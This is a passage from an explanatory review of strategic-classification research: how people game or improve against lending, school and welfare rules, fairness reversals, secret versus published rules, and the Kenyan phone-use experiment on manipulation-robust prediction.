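The subsidy, however, now helps group B. If the school keeps the cut-off at 60 and pays half of group B's costs, 100 people in the group reach the standard instead of 50. Only the school is worse off, and it again pays 52.5. Jin and colleagues' case for subsidising honest effort is compatible with Hu and colleagues' warning about subsidies because they concern different kinds of effort.

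Milli and colleagues accept that a burden on qualified people may be worth imposing if the rule also helps unqualified people improve. Social burden is also an incomplete measure because it counts every hour of study as a loss, even if the student later benefits from what she learned. The fall in applicants' net benefit in Tsirtsis and colleagues' three-group example has the same limitation. A strict standard can also protect the people it turns away, because a loan that someone cannot repay may leave her worse off than no loan. Milli and colleagues leave unqualified people out of their measure partly for this reason.

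But a benefit to those who meet a standard doesn't help people for whom trying costs too much. In the example, members of group B who start between 40 and 49 would be as qualified as their counterparts in group A if they reached 60, but they don't improve, only because learning costs them twice as much.

### Learning the rule from friends

Keeping the rule secret doesn't remove these inequalities. Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy favours people with many contacts. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance writers who shared advice in private chat groups on gaming Amazon's recommendations. In *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2021) study the same problem when every change to a person's features can alter their true quality.

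In one model, the decision-maker hides a linear scoring rule, and each group estimates it from the features and scores of its own members. If those records don't show how a feature affects the score, people assume it doesn't count and don't work on it. The decision-maker knows this and chooses the rule that produces the most total improvement.

Suppose a bank keeps its scoring rule secret, and borrowers infer it from their friends' scores. A borrower's quality is 0.6 × savings + 0.8 × payment record. People in one group have friends with all kinds of savings and payment records. In the other group nobody has a payment record yet, so people can learn only how much weight the rule gives savings. For everyone, the effort a change takes is half its squared length, and the squares of the rule's weights must add up to 1. By the paper's formula, the best secret rule gives savings a weight of 0.83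 and payment record 0.55. Savings get more weight because both groups can learn how they count. The better-informed group then gains 0.94 in quality and the other gains 0.50. If the bank published weights of 0.6 and 0.8, both groups would gain 1.

Bechavod and colleagues prove that when costs are equal, the difference in gains is at most the distance between the two groups' views of the true weights. Here that distance is 0.8, and the difference in gains is 0.44.

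Unequal information combined with unequal costs can even leave a group worse off than it started. One of the paper's examples has two features, study and paid work, of which only study matters. Working gets in the way of studying for the first group, but makes it easier for the second, whose wages pay for lessons. The rule that does the most good overall penalises paid work, because this pushes the first group towards study. The second group has learned only about the penalty, so its members work less and therefore study less. They lose about 1 unit of quality for every 13 that the first group gains.

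Bechavod and colleagues prove that this can't happen in several cases:

- One group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's, however different their information.
- The groups know about entirely separate aspects of the rule.
- Everyone knows the rule, and it uses the true weights.

In the last case, a bank has a reason to publish even if it cares mainly about accuracy, because the true weights are also the most accurate. However, the bank has to know those weights.

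The researchers also calculated responses for Taiwanese credit-card holders and for people in an American income dataset, using age, education, marital status or country as a stand-in for social circles. When costs were equal, every group improved. The difference in gains was only 0.05 between card holders with more and less education, but 0.66 between people from Western countries and everyone else in the income data. When costs differed, some groups got worse. The researchers chose the groupings by judgement and had no data on what people knew about a rule.

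However, more transparency can widen the disparity between groups. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) studies a model in which everyone receives a noisy signal of the rule and groups differ in their costs. When people combine the signal correctly with their prior beliefs, the disparity is often smallest at an intermediate level of transparency. Publishing the full rule closes gaps in knowledge, but it also lets people with low costs take full advantage of those low costs.

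### When a fair rule becomes less fair

A decision-maker may try to reduce inequality by adding a fairness requirement to the rule, such as similar acceptance rates for both groups. In *Unfairness Despite Awareness*, Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021) show that such a rule can become less fair than one without the requirement once people respond to it.

Suppose there are 100 people in each group. In the advantaged group, 30 score 60 or more, 30 score in the fifties, 20 in the forties and 20 below that. In the disadvantaged group, the numbers are 20, 10, 40 and 30. The ordinary rule has a cut-off of 50. The fair rule has a cut-off of 60, which narrows the difference in acceptance rates because more advantaged than disadvantaged people score in the fifties. Everyone then learns that they can raise their score by up to 10 points.

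| Rule | Accepted if nobody responds (advantaged, disadvantaged) | Difference | Accepted after people respond | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, cut-off 50 | 60, 30 | 30 | 80, 70 | 10 |
| Fair, cut-off 60 | 30, 20 | 10 | 60, 30 | 30 |

The people the fair rule excluded were just below its cut-off, so they were best able to get back in. Under the ordinary rule, the people just below the cut-off were mostly disadvantaged, and they benefited instead.

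Estornell and colleagues prove that, when the rule uses a single score and a few technical conditions hold, a reversal happens for some range of manipulation budgets if and only if the fair rule has a higher cut-off than the ordinary rule. This is likely when advantaged people are over-represented just above the ordinary cut-off. The later version of the paper, *Group-Fair Classification with Strategic Agents* (2023), adds that there is no reversal if the fair rule achieves fairness by accepting more people from the disadvantaged group.

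With simulated responses, reversals were common in data on law students and on crime in different communities, but infrequent in data on reoffending once the rule used several features. The stricter fair rule can also become more accurate than the other rule, because it is harder to game.

Estornell and colleagues assume that all change is gaming. Their result on accuracy depends on this assumption, but the reversal in acceptance rates does not. The table would be the same if everyone had added their 10 points by studying, although that would affect whether the people accepted deserved to be.

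### Fairness and the incentive to improve

In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh let people game or improve, and let the firm set a different cut-off for each group. In their model, improving takes more effort than gaming but tends to raise the score further, and it always makes an unqualified person qualified.

They give conditions under which a firm that anticipates these responses sets a higher cut-off than one that doesn't. Fewer unqualified people then get in by gaming. If improving doesn't take too much effort, both qualified and unqualified people do more of it. But the number of qualified people who have to game their way in also rises. This is the burden Milli and colleagues described, and it remains even when people can improve.

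Fairness constraints usually lead the firm to lower the cut-off for the disadvantaged group and raise it for the advantaged one. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that, within a certain range of cut-offs, this reduces improvement in the disadvantaged group and increases it in the advantaged group. Disadvantaged people who would have had to improve can now get in as they are or by gaming. The same conflict appears in the school example with real learning. If the school lowered group B's cut-off from 60 to 50, it would admit 305 people from each group, but nobody in group B would become qualified, compared with 50 under the common cut-off. Halving group B's costs would also produce equal admissions, and all 305 would be qualified.

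In simulations based on American credit scores, requiring equal acceptance rates did the most harm when the firm ignored how people would respond to its rule. The firm cut the threshold for Black borrowers sharply, and fewer of them improved than under a rule with no fairness constraint. A firm that anticipated responses needed a much smaller cut, because it could count on some borrowers to improve, and it preserved most of the incentive to do so.

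The simulations probably overstate the effect of improvement. In them, an unqualified borrower who improves gains between 45% and 85% of the score scale. The cited evidence is of gains of 45 to 85 points, and FICO scores run from 300 to 850, so the real share would be closer to 8% to 15%. The simulations also assume that both groups face the same costs and get the same results from their effort, so they leave out the inequality in Hu and colleagues' model, where a higher cut-off can put acceptance beyond the reach of qualified people in the group with higher costs.

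## How do real people respond to published rules?

Most of the tests described so far used real records but calculated how people would respond. The main exception is the field experiment in Kenya, whose early results appeared in 2020. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) gives a fuller account with much more data. The researchers paid people in Nairobi according to how they used their phones, showed the payment rule to some and hid it from others, and compared an ordinary rule with one that accounted for manipulation.

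### Paying people for how they use their phones

The experiment imitated "digital credit", in which a lender's app calculates applicants' credit scores from data on how they use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had a loan of this kind at the time. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they paid people for using their phones like a certain type of person, such as a high earner.

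The researchers recruited 1,557 adults, who answered a survey about their income and other characteristics and installed the researchers' app. It recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, including calls, texts and battery level. Participants received about 100 Kenyan shillings ($1) a week for uploading their data. Most weeks they could also earn an extra payment, and the researchers chose at random what each person's payment would depend on.

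1. In control weeks it didn't depend on phone use at all, so the data showed people's natural behaviour.
2. In other weeks it depended on a single behaviour. For example, some people earned 12 shillings for every call they received.
3. In the last eight weeks it depended on a formula that combined up to three behaviours. The app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that the person was, say, a high earner.

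Borrowers who use such apps for years may discover easier ways to change their data. To imitate this in the study reported in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), researchers discussed ways to change different kinds of behaviour with every participant at the start. Participants therefore probably knew more about gaming than most new borrowers would.

### What it takes to change a behaviour

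The researchers assumed that the cost of changing a behaviour rises with the square of the change. A person who earns β for each unit of the behaviour then changes it by

a = γβ/c,

where c measures how hard the behaviour is to change and γ is the person's gaming ability, which is about 1 on average. This is the best response in Hennessy and Goodhart's model with gaming ability added. Since the researchers chose β at random and could measure a, they could estimate c for each behaviour and see how much γ varied.

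Participants sent about 25 more texts a week for each extra cent per text, but called only about 0.5 more people for each extra cent per person called during working hours. The estimates for single behaviours are imprecise (the standard error for texts is 16), but together they leave little doubt that people responded. Based on the estimated costs of changing behaviour, a reward of 1 cent leads an average participant to send about 29 more texts, make about two more calls or receive about one more call.

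The response grew roughly in proportion to the payment, as the formula implies. But people responded less to deductions than to rewards, the opposite of what prospect theory would suggest. This may be because someone who sends few texts can't cut back by much.

Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change behaviour as someone at the 10th. People who described their technical skills as advanced found it only about 9% easier than others, so a lender could infer little from those skills about who was gaming.

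### An ordinary rule and an adjusted one

Both rules predict a characteristic y, such as income, from phone use. With a single behaviour x, the prediction is α + βx. The ordinary rule uses the α and β that minimise the average of (y − α − βx)² when x is people's natural behaviour. The adjusted rule minimises the average of

[y − α − β(x + γβ/c)]²,

where x + γβ/c is what people would do in response to the rule itself. The researchers didn't know each person's γ when they applied the rule, so they averaged over its estimated distribution.

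As in Frankel and Kartik's model, the adjustment to β matters because people differ in gaming ability. When the researchers left the unexplained part of these differences out of their model, it ranked rules no better than one that assumed nobody would respond.

These are the two rules for income, in cents per action:

| Behaviour during the week | Ordinary rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made | +0.625 | +0.542 |
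| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | +0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received from 6 to 10 pm | 0 | −0.121 |

In the control weeks, high earners made more calls and sent fewer texts. Calls are much harder to change than texts, so the adjusted rule keeps most of the weight on calls but cuts the weight on sent texts by nearly three quarters.

Some participants learned only which characteristic the app was looking for and how much they could earn. The others also saw the formula in plain words and sliders that calculated their payment for any amount of phone use. People in focus groups had trouble with decimals, so the app rounded the weights and quoted them as, for example, 5 shillings for every ten calls (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight 2026, online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*). Participants who had seen the formula for a characteristic were never later given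 a hidden formula for the same characteristic.

### What people did with the rule

When participants could see the formula, about 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction it rewarded. When the formula was hidden, only about 39% were, and 21% of the estimates were statistically significant in the wrong direction. People who couldn't see the formula evidently tried to guess it, and often guessed wrong.

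It is less clear whether people who saw the formula responded by the right amount. Given the estimated costs, an average participant's best response to the ordinary income rule was to send about 11 fewer texts and make about one more call, which would raise the week's payment by only about 5 cents. Participants who saw an income formula sent about 18 fewer texts (standard error 11) and made about 14 more calls (standard error 13). These estimates are compatible with a best response, a much larger response or almost none.

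The effect on the rules' accuracy is clearer, because the researchers could combine the results for income and seven other characteristics, including intelligence and marital status. They measured error as the typical difference (root mean squared error) between the payment people received under a rule and the payment they should have received given their true characteristics.

| Typical error, all characteristics | Ordinary rule | Adjusted rule |
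|---|---|---|
| Expected if nobody responds | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Predicted if everyone sees the rule and responds optimally | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Actual, rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Actual, rule shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Showing people the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%, the same as in the 2020 results. Showing them the adjusted rule instead produced an error only 9.3% above that of the hidden ordinary rule. A decision-maker who has to publish could therefore avoid about 59% of this increase in error by switching to the adjusted rule. The standard error of the 59% estimate is 19 percentage points, so the true share could be much smaller or larger.

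The 2020 figure for the adjusted rule, about 8%, was based on only three characteristics and 468 weekly results from people who saw a rule. The later estimate uses eight characteristics and 2,544 weekly results. For income alone, the adjusted rule's error was $0.19 lower, which could easily be due to chance.

The best-response model did well for the adjusted rule, predicting an error of $4.02 when the actual error was $4.13. For the ordinary rule, it predicted that the error would more than double once people saw the rule, but the error rose by only about a quarter. A decision-maker who relied on the model would have chosen the better rule, but would have expected it to reduce the error by $3.76 instead of $0.51.

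Secrecy worked better here than in Ghalme and colleagues' simulations. One likely reason is that the Kenyan payments changed gradually with behaviour. Someone who misjudged the rule slightly earned slightly less, whereas a loan applicant who stops just below a cut-off gets nothing. The participants also had no past decisions to learn from.

### How far the Kenyan result reaches

The experiment measured manipulation rather than improvement. Making more calls doesn't raise anyone's income, and the researchers compared each week's payment with a characteristic they had recorded at the start. The 2020 paper explicitly leaves out behaviour that affects the outcome, such as studying for a test. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that people act on a published rule, but none about whether a rule can make them better qualified.

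The gain from the adjusted rule may also be smaller for other predictions. Björkegren and colleagues chose characteristics partly because the two rules differed enough to compare. They added this criterion after registering their plan and say it tends to select characteristics whose rules are more sensitive to manipulation. Some characteristics measured earlier phone use, such as the number of texts sent in the first week. In the 2020 paper, phone data explained about 76% of the variation in overall phone activity but only about 2% of the variation in either income or intelligence.

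A server failure forced the researchers to exclude one week of the experiment's final stage. They also had to choose the rules before their final cost estimates were ready, and a mistake in the early calculations slightly changed their estimate of how much gaming ability varied. According to the model, the typical rule they used still achieved 90% of the improvement possible with the final estimates. The analysis covers only weeks in which people opted in and uploaded their data. People opted in before seeing the rule, so the rule could not affect that choice, but it could affect who uploaded data afterwards.

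Few lenders could spend months paying people to make calls to learn how hard calls are to change, so the researchers also tried a cheaper method. They asked 171 people, including research staff and online workers in the United States, how Kenyans would respond to different rewards. The answers correlated at only 0.30 with the costs measured in the experiment. In simulations, however, adjusting the income rule with the survey's costs still produced about four fifths of the improvement that the measured costs did. The survey did not improve the intelligence rule.

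Another easy option is to keep refitting the ordinary rule as people respond to it. In simulations based on the measured costs, this worked about as well as the adjusted rule after four rounds, but got worse in later rounds. When predicting intelligence, the refitted rule eventually did worse than one that had never been refitted.

### Misjudging what counts

The participants who saw the Kenyan rules had a calculator to help them, but most people have to judge for themselves how much each feature matters. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) find that people who misperceive a rule's weights put too much effort into some features and too little into others.

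Suppose a lender gives payment history 80% of the weight and savings 20%, and accepts anyone with a combined score of at least 60. Applicants think the two count equally. One applicant has 50 for payment history and 70 for savings. She thinks her score is 60 and does nothing, but her true score is 54 and the lender rejects her. Another has 70 for payment history and 30 for savings. His true score of 62 is already enough, but he thinks it is only 50 and works to add 20 points across the two features.

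Mistakes like these can help or hurt the decision-maker. The lender avoids a bad loan if the first applicant was a bad risk who would have gamed her way to 60, but loses a customer if she was a good risk. Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that people with biased perceptions can leave a firm either better or worse off than fully rational people would. The possible harm is less obvious, since a firm might be expected to gain when people are bad at gaming its rule.

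Their user studies support the hypothesis that people's responses to an algorithm are biased in this way. Unlike the random errors in the noisy-response model, these errors are systematic, so a decision-maker who wants to allow for them has to know which features people overrate. Even an accurate explanation of which features count may leave people with the wrong idea of how much each one counts.

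### Rules in actual use

Studies of rules in use show how people respond when much more than a few dollars is at stake, but it is harder to tell from them why people's data changed. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* cites research by Camacho and Conover on a Colombian rule for welfare eligibility. After local officials learned the rule, manipulation reached an amount equal to 7% of the national health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover also mention anecdotes about people moving or hiding assets, and borrowing and lending children.

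Hiding an asset doesn't make a household poorer, so this was gaming. Nobody would want a welfare rule, unlike a lending rule, to encourage "improvement" in the strict sense. The qualification for welfare is poverty, so a household could improve only by becoming poorer.

The same paper describes an experiment in Indonesia by Banerjee and colleagues, who added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census. In a follow-up survey, people underreported owning one by 16%, apparently to seem less wealthy. No published rule counted televisions against them, but the question alone made people suspect one. A decision-maker who wants to keep a rule secret may therefore reveal part of it just by collecting the data.

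In the New York exams mentioned earlier, teachers changed the scores, not the students being judged. Standard models leave this possibility out because they assume that each individual changes their own features at their own cost. The New York case also shows how researchers can identify gaming. A cluster of scores just above a cut-off could come from gaming or from students who study until they can pass. But the grading reforms removed the cluster without changing students' reasons to study, so it must have come from the grading.

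When lenders keep their rules secret, some borrowers still game them, and others change their behaviour in ways that may be improvement. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a man who used 30 SIM cards to study an African lender's decisions for several months. Once he understood its algorithm, he took $30,000 in one day and vanished. They also cite a 2018 survey in Kenya and Tanzania, in which people listed the hope of a larger digital loan among their top five reasons for saving in their mobile accounts. The survey can't show whether these savers become better able to repay or withdraw the money as soon as they have the loan.

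Advice on credit scores is just as hard to classify. The 2020 paper reports more than 50,000 websites and 3,000 YouTube videos containing the phrase "hack your credit score". This shows that many people want to know how lenders judge them, but some of the advice may well be to pay bills on time.

People also learn from repeated contact with a rule. In Chile, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak studied inspections meant to stop vendors from selling an endangered fish during a ban. More enforcement could help vendors learn how the inspections worked and get better at avoiding them. Models usually assume that each person acts only once, so they leave out this learning. A test that lasts a few weeks may also understate how much people eventually game a rule.

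Podimata cites further studies of strategic adaptation in economics, computer science and public policy, including some in settings where people could either improve or game the rule. For example, a hospital that wants a better public report card can treat its patients better or avoid the sickest ones. To tell these responses apart, researchers need to measure the outcome itself after people respond, not just the features the rule uses. A lender could do this by showing its rule to a random half of its applicants and later comparing how many in each half would repay, but to observe repayment it would have to lend to some people it would normally reject.

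### Adjusted rules outside research

The studies of rules in use concern ordinary rules, not rules designed to anticipate people's responses. In October 2025, Björkegren and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other work that had built a rule of the latter kind, put it into use and evaluated it under real manipulation. Their test used research participants and small payments. A lender using this kind of rule would face applicants with far more to gain, and some would have years to learn how the rule works.

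Some newer theory tries to describe people more realistically. Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2026), in *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics*, drop the assumption that customers know a bank's rule perfectly and calculate their best response. In their model, people copy others who are doing better. From time to time, one customer compares her results with those of another customer of the same type and copies him with probability

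1 / (1 + e^(−s(f₂ − f₁))),

where f₁ is her own payoff, f₂ is his, and s measures how strongly people react to the difference. If s is 5 and he is better off by 0.2, she copies him with a probability of 73%. Banks copy one another in the same way.

Each bank is either moderate or strict. Unqualified customers can fake a better record or pay more to improve, and qualified customers can stay as they are or pay to raise their scores further. If moderate banks can't detect faking, they tend to either stay moderate, in which case unqualified customers fake their records, or become strict, in which case qualified customers have to spend more than they should.

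Bad outcomes for customers become more common when there are fewer banks, though not always steadily. They can persist even if moderate banks detect all faking. This may be because, under the paper's payoffs, strict and moderate banks accept the same people and earn the same profit once qualified customers are used to making the extra effort and unqualified ones are faking. A strict bank then gains nothing by relaxing its rule, even though a moderate rule would give unqualified customers a reason to improve. Couto and colleagues derive these results from assumed payoffs but have not yet tested them on real banks or customers.
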